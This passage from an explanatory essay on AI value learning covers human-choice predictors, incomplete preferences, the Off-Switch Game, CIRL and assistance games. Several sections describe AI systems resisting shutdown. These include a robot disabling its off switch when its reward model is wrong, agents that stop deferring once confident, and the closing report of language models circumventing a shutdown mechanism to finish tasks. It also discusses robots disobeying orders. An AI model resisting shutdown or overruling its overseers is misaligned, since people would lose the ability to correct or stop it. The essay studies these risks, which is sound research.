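### Small models and unfamiliar tasks

Centaur's size contributes little to its accuracy on new participants. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, and compared them with their reproduction of Centaur. Under their tightest limit on how many parameters fine-tuning could change, a model needed 8 billion parameters to match the reproduction. Under a looser limit, 0.6 billion were enough, less than a hundredth of Centaur's size. Averaged over eight models, fine-tuning reduced the loss by 0.19, while going from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters reduced it by only 0.02.

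Model size mattered much more on 18 experiments that were not in the training data. On these, the same eight models had losses of 0.79 to 1.03, compared with 0.51 to 0.54 on Psych-101, and the largest model in each family did best. Only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat a 14-billion-parameter model that had not been fine-tuned.

This matters for value learning because a system would meet many situations that psychologists have not tested in experiments. For familiar tasks, Oh and Gobet suggest using such models to estimate the noise ceiling, which is the best prediction anyone could make given how variable people are. They regard these estimates as unvalidated for other tasks. Adding participants to the same experiments would help little, since each doubling of the data brought a smaller gain. Oh and Gobet think a wider range of experiments would probably help more.

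### What a predictor of choices adds to preference inference

Designers can use a noise ceiling to check a handwritten observation model. Hong and colleagues' guarantee depends on the model's divergence from the person, D, which designers cannot normally measure, but the difference between the model's loss and a better predictor's gives a lower limit on D. The task-specific models' loss was on average 0.13 higher than Centaur's, so their average divergence from people was at least about 0.13, and more if Centaur is imperfect. In the earlier tea example, where c was 0.09, a D of 0.13 would allow a squared error of 2.9, so the estimate of how much more the guest values one drink than the other could be off by 1.7 on a scale from −2.2 to 2.2.

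A predictor can also show where the handwritten model goes wrong. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which people chose between two products, each with good or bad ratings from four experts of differing reliability. They used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to generate a rule for these choices, in which people pick the product with more good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies gave a formula that fitted the choices as well as Centaur did.

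Unlike Centaur, that formula has parts a designer can interpret. The designer can check whether people give reliable experts too little weight and, if so, correct for it. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) automates more of this process. Agents driven by a Gemini model develop theories from experiments on 25 participants simulated by Centaur, and the researchers check those theories against ten experiments on real people. This could make handwritten planners easier to improve, but someone still has to decide which parts of the resulting theory describe people's mistakes.

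Using Centaur itself as the observation model is harder, because it has no variable marked as a preference. It estimates

P(next choice | instructions, earlier choices and outcomes)

A designer could try writing each candidate preference into a language model's instructions, as proposed earlier for interpreting speech. Suppose the model predicts that a guest described as a tea-lover accepts tea 98% of the time, and one described as a coffee-lover 82% of the time. The designer then has the polite-guest model without anyone having to write it. If the model predicts 90% for both, the designer can't learn anything about a guest's taste from seeing them accept tea, even if 90% is the correct rate for guests overall.

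The tests with missing instructions therefore matter more for preference inference than for prediction. Oh and Gobet's models kept 84% of their advantage without any instructions, so changing the goal stated in the instructions may barely change their predictions. In many tasks, the outcomes people received, such as points won or lost, may also reveal the goal. A direct test would give people and the model the same task under each of several goals and check whether the model's choices change as people's do. Even a model that passed would have learned only about goals that people were assigned.

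The choice of language model also affects how accurately it predicts behaviour. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports a follow-up by Binz and colleagues using about 26 million responses from 208,000 people. In three families of models, versions trained only to predict text predicted people's answers better than versions developers had turned into assistants. Training for reasoning reduced accuracy the most, and the gap between the text-prediction and assistant versions grew with each generation of models. A developer who asks a chatbot how a user would behave is therefore probably using the less accurate version.

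No one appears to have published a method that recovers people's rewards by inverting Centaur or one of its successors. Schwarzer and colleagues come closest to learning the inference from data, but their method needs known rewards, which most records of behaviour lack. The Decoder reports that the larger dataset includes details such as age, nationality and questionnaire answers, which might help a model distinguish between people. But Oh and Gobet point out that neither dataset tracks the same person across experiments. Researchers therefore cannot use them to check whether a preference inferred from someone's choices in one task predicts their choices in another.

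## The case that good-enough models can be built, premise by premise

Without a way to check inferred preferences, the belief that Christiano attributed to IRL researchers, that "we'll be able to construct good-enough models", remains a bet. It combines three claims:

- People have preferences of the kind the models describe. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, make it a key assumption that a person acts, "at least probabilistically, in accordance with a utility function".
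- Researchers can describe how those preferences lead to behaviour accurately enough for the purpose. This is the claim Christiano reported.
- Where the description is wrong, a system that is uncertain, asks questions and defers to people will do little harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that machines are safer when they are suitably uncertain about what they should be aiming for.

Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, stated much of this argument conditionally in a comment on Armstrong's 2016 post. He wrote that some variant of the assistance game might be enough to align an AI if we could model people as having well-defined values and being irrational in predictable ways, and if researchers had solved certain other technical problems. He was worried that some researchers thought people could be modeled this way.

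### Whether people have preferences of the right kind

A reward function gives every option a number, so it implies that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the person either prefers one or values them equally. Some choices don't seem to fit this. Suppose a graduate can't rank a career in law against a career in music, and picks each half the time. Raising the legal salary slightly doesn't change how often she picks law, although she takes the better paid of two otherwise identical law jobs 99% of the time. If she had valued the two careers equally, the raise would have led her to choose law almost every time.

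No reward function reproduces all these choices under noisy rationality. If a system's data contain each of the three comparisons equally often, the best fit gives her an 81% chance of choosing the better-paid law job over the other law job, and a 68% chance of choosing it over music. The system therefore underestimates how carefully she chooses between law jobs, and wrongly predicts that a small raise would draw her away from music.

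Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove a general version of this. A person who has to choose between options she cannot compare will look irrational to the system, because she may choose differently on different occasions. They point out that developers of language models usually force such choices by making raters pick one of two answers.

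One remedy is to drop completeness. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest giving each option an interval or several values instead of a single number. If the intervals for law and music overlap, the model implies no preference between them, and a small raise need not create one.

Spizzirri (2026) objects in *The Specification Trap* that this only postpones the problem, because the system still has to act. It can weight the values against each other, which brings back the single scale, or it can pick arbitrarily or ask a person every time. For the graduate, asking is the obvious answer, and even an arbitrary pick does no harm if neither career is worse. But a series of arbitrary picks can do harm. A system that swaps the better-paid law job for music, and then music for the worse-paid law job, has cost her the raise, so it needs to keep track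 of what it has already turned down. The objection is stronger when there are too many decisions to ask about and several people's interests are at stake. Spizzirri's example is a content moderation system that has to balance free expression against safety.

Spizzirri calls the assumption of a utility function "a normative commitment disguised as a modeling choice". His argument relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin was right, there are no correct weights for such values, so more data cannot reveal them. Spizzirri supports this premise mainly by pointing to Berlin's influence, so a reader who thinks that people do trade such values off, however reluctantly, has little reason to change their mind.

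Another objection, made by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, is that people often construct a preference when they need one, from more basic reasons and values. Economists have a similar dispute. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in 2016 that economists who try to correct people's choices for psychological errors are assuming an "inner rational agent", whose coherent preferences would emerge once the errors were removed. They saw no psychological grounds for believing in such an agent. For example, a cafeteria customer might take whichever comes first, the fruit or the cake. Correcting for the effect of position leaves no evidence of which one the customer prefers, and perhaps the customer has no preference. If every hypothesis in a Bayesian system includes a preference, the system cannot reach that conclusion and will stay as uncertain about what the customer prefers as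 it was at the start.

In the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*, the post's author argues that a suitable utility function exists because, in theory, someone could rank every possible course of action, take the best and find a utility function that makes it optimal. Another commenter replies that the ranking would involve difficult judgement calls, and that people would always be nervous about getting them wrong by a standard they could not properly describe. Even if the ranking exists, it may not influence what people do now. An observation model needs that influence, because without it behaviour is not evidence about the ranking.

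Another reply is Russell's reported view that an AI should learn how people want to deliberate. A commenter on the post *What is ambitious value learning?* proposed a two-stage version. The AI would first learn what conditions people want to live under while they work out their values. These might include safety, time to think and philosophical help. The AI would then learn people's full utility function only from lives that meet those conditions.

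The post's author pointed out that this proposal has its own observation model, in which people may be mistaken about anything except how they want their lives to go. The commenter conceded that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his own life to go, too. The author agreed that the model was wrong, but thought it might still lead to a utility function close enough for a great future. He also doubted that deliberation has a single outcome, since the goals a person ends up with may depend on which convincing moral argument they hear first.

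The most modest defence is that preferences are a useful approximation, which may be good enough for some purposes but not others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves describe rational choice theory as wildly successful and the foundation of modern economics, and they do not claim to have a decisive argument against any one of its assumptions.

### Accurate enough for what

Narrow value learning means learning what someone wants within a limited task. Ambitious value learning means learning values good enough to guide a system far more capable than people. Christiano proposes a standard that covers everything in between. In each domain where AI can act effectively, it should also be able to use that ability to pursue goals it has inferred from users, so what counts as good enough rises with the system's abilities. Researchers can use the standard to see whether their ability to control AI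 is falling behind their ability to build it.

His exception for driving may not extend to designing a city, partly because a more capable system searches more options and so has more chances to find one that the model gets wrong. Suppose a model badly overrates one plan in a thousand, and that a plan it overrates always looks like the best one available. A system that picks one of ten routes across town will meet such a plan about 1% of the time. With an equally accurate model, a system that searches 10,000 designs for a city will almost certainly find one and choose it.

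Driving is also forgiving because most drivers are competent, so a system that copies them does well even if it models their mistakes poorly. A passenger who dislikes the route can say so at the next junction. By contrast, the residents of a badly designed city may not discover what is wrong for decades, and copying expert planners is not enough if the system is meant to do better than they do.

Critics of the whole approach largely accept it for narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider reward learning unsuitable beyond narrow tasks and contexts where people are willing to weigh their values against one another. Spizzirri says that a fixed specification of values is often adequate for tools that have a bounded task and outside monitoring. He worries that more autonomous systems change the world in which designers specified the values. For example, an assistant that has to obtain consent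 may build so much rapport with its users that they approve things they would once have refused. Their approval then becomes weaker evidence of what they want, and a fixed observation model will not reflect the change. Spizzirri favours systems whose values stay open to revision, but he acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such systems can be built.

Narrow systems might help people reach the ambitious goal. The IRL researcher who commented on Armstrong's post expected AI assistants to help people analyse far-reaching decisions, keep their options open and build the next generation of aligned systems, but added that the process was not well understood. Wei Dai replied that AI tends to help first with activities we understand mathematically, such as chess and proofs. He expected moral philosophy to be among the last, so the process would start with people who do not know their values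 or are wrong about them. Christiano tentatively thought that philosophical mistakes would do only modest damage over the next "subjective century", and that researchers should treat them as a separate problem from controlling AI. If he is right, a model only has to be good enough to keep people in charge while they work through these questions.

### Why an uncertain robot might let itself be switched off

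*The Off-Switch Game* analyses when a robot whose goal is to serve its owner will let the owner stop it. The robot can act at once, bypassing the off switch; announce its plan and wait for the owner to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0. The owner knows what the plan is worth, but the robot has only a probability distribution over that value.

Suppose a garden robot is deciding whether to cut down a tree. It thinks there is a 70% chance that this is worth +10 to the owner and a 30% chance that it is worth −10.

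| Robot's choice | If the plan is good | If the plan is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the tree down at once | 10 | −10 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for an owner who is always right | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Wait for an owner who is right 60% of the time | 6 | −4 | 3 |

The robot gains 3 by waiting for an owner who is always right, because that owner stops bad plans and allows good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational owner is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad. The robot would gain nothing from a switch that lightning might trip, because lightning is no evidence about the tree.

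If the owner is right with probability q, waiting is worth 10q − 3, which is more than 4 only when q is above 0.7. With equal stakes on both sides, the robot waits only if it thinks the owner is more reliable than its own best guess. A robot that is 95% sure the plan is good will wait only for an owner who is right more than 95% of the time.

For a robot whose belief about the plan's value U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the incentive to wait as

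Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

where π(U) is the probability that the owner allows a plan of value U, π′ is the rate at which this probability rises with U, and C is the event that the owner overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the owner's decisions follow the plan's value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the owner's interventions were random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not think a robot should always wait. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

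Designers cannot secure deference by making a robot as uncertain as possible, because it could not then tell which plans are worth proposing. In the calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. In the game, the owner's decision is also the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources may do better by disabling the switch, learning more and then deciding for itself.

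*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recasts the problem as a game of incomplete information, in which a chance move determines what the plan is worth. Benavoli and colleagues criticise this version for modelling an irrational owner as someone who minimises their own utility. In their own model, the robot learns from preferences communicated by a person who is assumed to reason well within cognitive limits. They prove that the robot will then stay under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about the person's utility function. A conventional reward model, which outputs a single number for each answer, does not represent this uncertainty.

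### When a wrong model removes the reason to wait

The garden robot's decision depends on its estimate of q, which comes from its observation model. Suppose the owner is right 95% of the time, so waiting is worth 6.5. A robot that estimates 65% expects only 3.5 from waiting, so it cuts the tree down at once. Overestimating q also leads to a worse choice. If the owner is right 60% of the time and the robot assumes 95%, it waits, which is worth 3, when acting at once would be worth 4. But the owner still makes the final decision when the robot waits.

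Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study this trade-off for robots that receive orders. They show that when a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers the person's preferences and acts on them can always do better than one that follows orders literally. The case for disobeying depends on the robot's model, however, because performance degrades when the robot is wrong about how rational the person is or which features they care about. They also study how a robot might begin to detect that its model is wrong, and suggest a middle ground in which robots decide intelligently when to obey but err on the side of obedience.

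An error in the list of possible preferences can be worse than an error about reliability. Suppose the tree contains a nest that the owner wants to protect, but none of the reward functions the robot considers gives any weight to birds. The robot is then certain that cutting down the tree is worth +10. If the owner reaches for the off switch, the robot can only conclude that the owner is making a mistake, so it does best by disabling the switch. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructs scenarios in which this kind of error removes the incentive to follow shutdown commands. Carey concludes that we should consider systems that obey such commands under weaker assumptions. The designers might need to get only one small, verified module right, rather than the whole prior or reward function.

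Deference may also end as the agent learns. A contributor to *Is CIRL a promising agenda*, a forum discussion, argues that once an assistance-game agent had learned a lot from a person, it would probably stop treating them as a source of new information, and would then stop deferring. This is harmless if the agent has learned the right thing. But after ten visits, the host who misread a polite guest was sure of the wrong drink at odds of about 1.3 million to one. A garden robot with that much confidence would wait only for an owner who made fewer than one mistake in 1.3 million decisions. Uncertainty therefore protects people only against possibilities that the robot's model includes.

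Watching the person for longer may not help, as the earlier block-building example suggested. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac generalise that example to any case where every action that best serves the person's real goal also best serves another goal. If k actions are best for the real goal and m for the other, seeing a person who almost always chooses a best action take one of the k multiplies the odds in favour of the real goal by m/k. When k and m are equal, the robot learns nothing about which of the two goals is real. It then has to ask a question, or the person has to act to inform it.

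### Assistants that learn the goal as they help

Researchers had solved assistance games only in toy settings with fewer than twenty possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. Each block correctly placed or removed earns them both a point, and each mistake loses them one. The assistant uses a neural network trained to predict the blueprint and the person's next action, and searches for helpful moves based on these predictions.

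To train the assistant, the researchers needed a simulated person. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of them with an experienced player helping, and compared eight models of human behaviour. Two models maximised reward, three imitated the recordings, and three started their planning from the imitations. The table shows four of the eight. The loss is the average of −log P over the actions of people building alone, where P is the probability the model gave to each action, so lower is better.

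| Human model | Loss | House complete after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising, with some randomness | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Reward-maximising, with search | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation plus planning | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The model in the first row approximates noisy rationality and predicted people worst. Pure imitation predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues chose imitation plus planning, which also tended to produce the best assistants, so this is another case where the most accurate predictor was not the most useful model.

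With this simulated person, the assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that imitated the expert helper built 3%. In a study with real people, participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than when they worked alone. If the assistant built a wall too high and the participant broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant could infer the right height and remove the others.

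The experiment is good evidence that a system can use a rough human model to infer a complicated goal and help with it, but it provides little evidence about whether the models can capture people's values. The researchers assigned every blueprint, so the goal existed before anyone acted, and they could match each recorded action to its goal. The assistant also trained with the correct scoring rule on houses from the same collection as the test houses.

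Laidlaw and colleagues outline a similar method for chatbots. One language model would play a user with a written task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, and less reason to deceive the user, because the judge would have the task description. The observation model would be the first model's imitation of a user. Developers would have to check that imitation carefully, since the training that turns a language model into an assistant seems to make it worse at simulating people.

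The assistant could also learn what a person's actions mean by trial and error. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game with many rounds. In each round, the human sees their current preference and acts, the assistant responds to that action, and both see the reward. The paper gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for such games. Over enough rounds, the pair's average reward reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction, under a standard assumption in complexity theory.

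The shortfall per round shrinks with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many rounds, or four times as many if the human and the assistant agree on a code beforehand. The assistant can do without an observation model only because it sees the true reward after every round, and the true reward is what value learning is supposed to infer. The human also has to follow a particular algorithm, and any changes in their preferences can't depend on what the assistant has done.

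Questions can make up for gaps in what people teach. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a person showing a robot how to carry a mug of coffee. The person consistently avoids the laptop but pays little attention to how close the mug gets to people. The robot keeps what it learned about the laptop and discards what it learned about people. It then asks the user to choose between two movements that differ in their distance from a person, and explains that it is unsure about this distance. In simulations with few questions, the method did up to 30.8% better than standard ways of choosing questions. In a user study, starting from what the robot kept and explaining the questions each significantly improved the inferred rewards.

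To interpret the answers, Merker and colleagues use the comparison model with a separate rationality parameter for each feature, and set it to zero for the features people are told to ignore. Suppose the robot asks the user to consider only distance, but the user picks the movement that passes closer to a person because the other one tilts the mug. The robot will wrongly infer that the user likes the mug to pass close to people. The method also needs a list of features that might matter. It can correct a belief about a feature on the list, but the garden robot will never ask its owner about birds if the list doesn't include them.

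### What remains if the bet fails

A designer who gives up on modelling how preferences lead to behaviour could have the system imitate people instead. Christiano expects ordinary progress in AI to produce systems that predict people fairly well and match the performance of experts. An imitator doesn't have to tell mistakes from preferences, since it copies the effects of both. But someone has to decide whom it should copy and under what conditions, which means judging when people act well. The system also has to imitate them closely. In Minecraft, a system that only imitated a builder fell behind real builders as its errors accumulated, though it had only 18 sessions to learn from.

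The system could also choose each action according to whether an overseer would approve of it. The overseer then does not have to specify long-term goals, and their foresight limits what the system does. This works only if the overseer can judge single actions. Laidlaw and colleagues decided against a comparison of this kind partly because more than half of an assistant's actions in Minecraft are usually movements, and it is unclear how anyone would compare a step left with a step up. To treat approval as a sign of a good action, the designer must assume that the overseer understood the action and that the system did not influence them into approving it. Armstrong was "pretty sure" that approval-based methods let the AI's actions affect the values it is supposed to learn.

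Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should instead follow explicit norms suited to its social role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. Benavoli and colleagues describe a shop's customer service agent who can refund a faulty product, refuse, or ask the customer to send it back for inspection. Under a norm-based approach, the shop's returns policy could settle what to do without anyone inferring what the customer or the staff want. But the agent would still have to judge whether the customer was telling the truth about the fault. That requires an observation model of how likely customers are to report a fault when there is none, though this model concerns facts about the product.

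Norms can also conflict. Spizzirri points out that an instruction to be helpful and harmless does not specify what to do when helping someone would cause harm. Agreeing on norms also requires finding out what people would accept, which they have reasons to misstate in a negotiation.

Some norms need very little interpretation. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving an instruction to shut down absolute priority over any task, however large the task's expected benefit. The garden robot would stop when told to, even if it was certain the tree should go. This is close to what Carey wanted, since the designers would not need a correct model of the owner's preferences, but it gives up the exception for the toddler in the car. Benavoli and colleagues also acknowledge that a system cannot easily learn such a priority from preference data.

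A written instruction to allow shutdown does not guarantee that a model will obey either. In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, language models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes circumvented a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction was in the system prompt, the part of the input that should take precedence over the rest.
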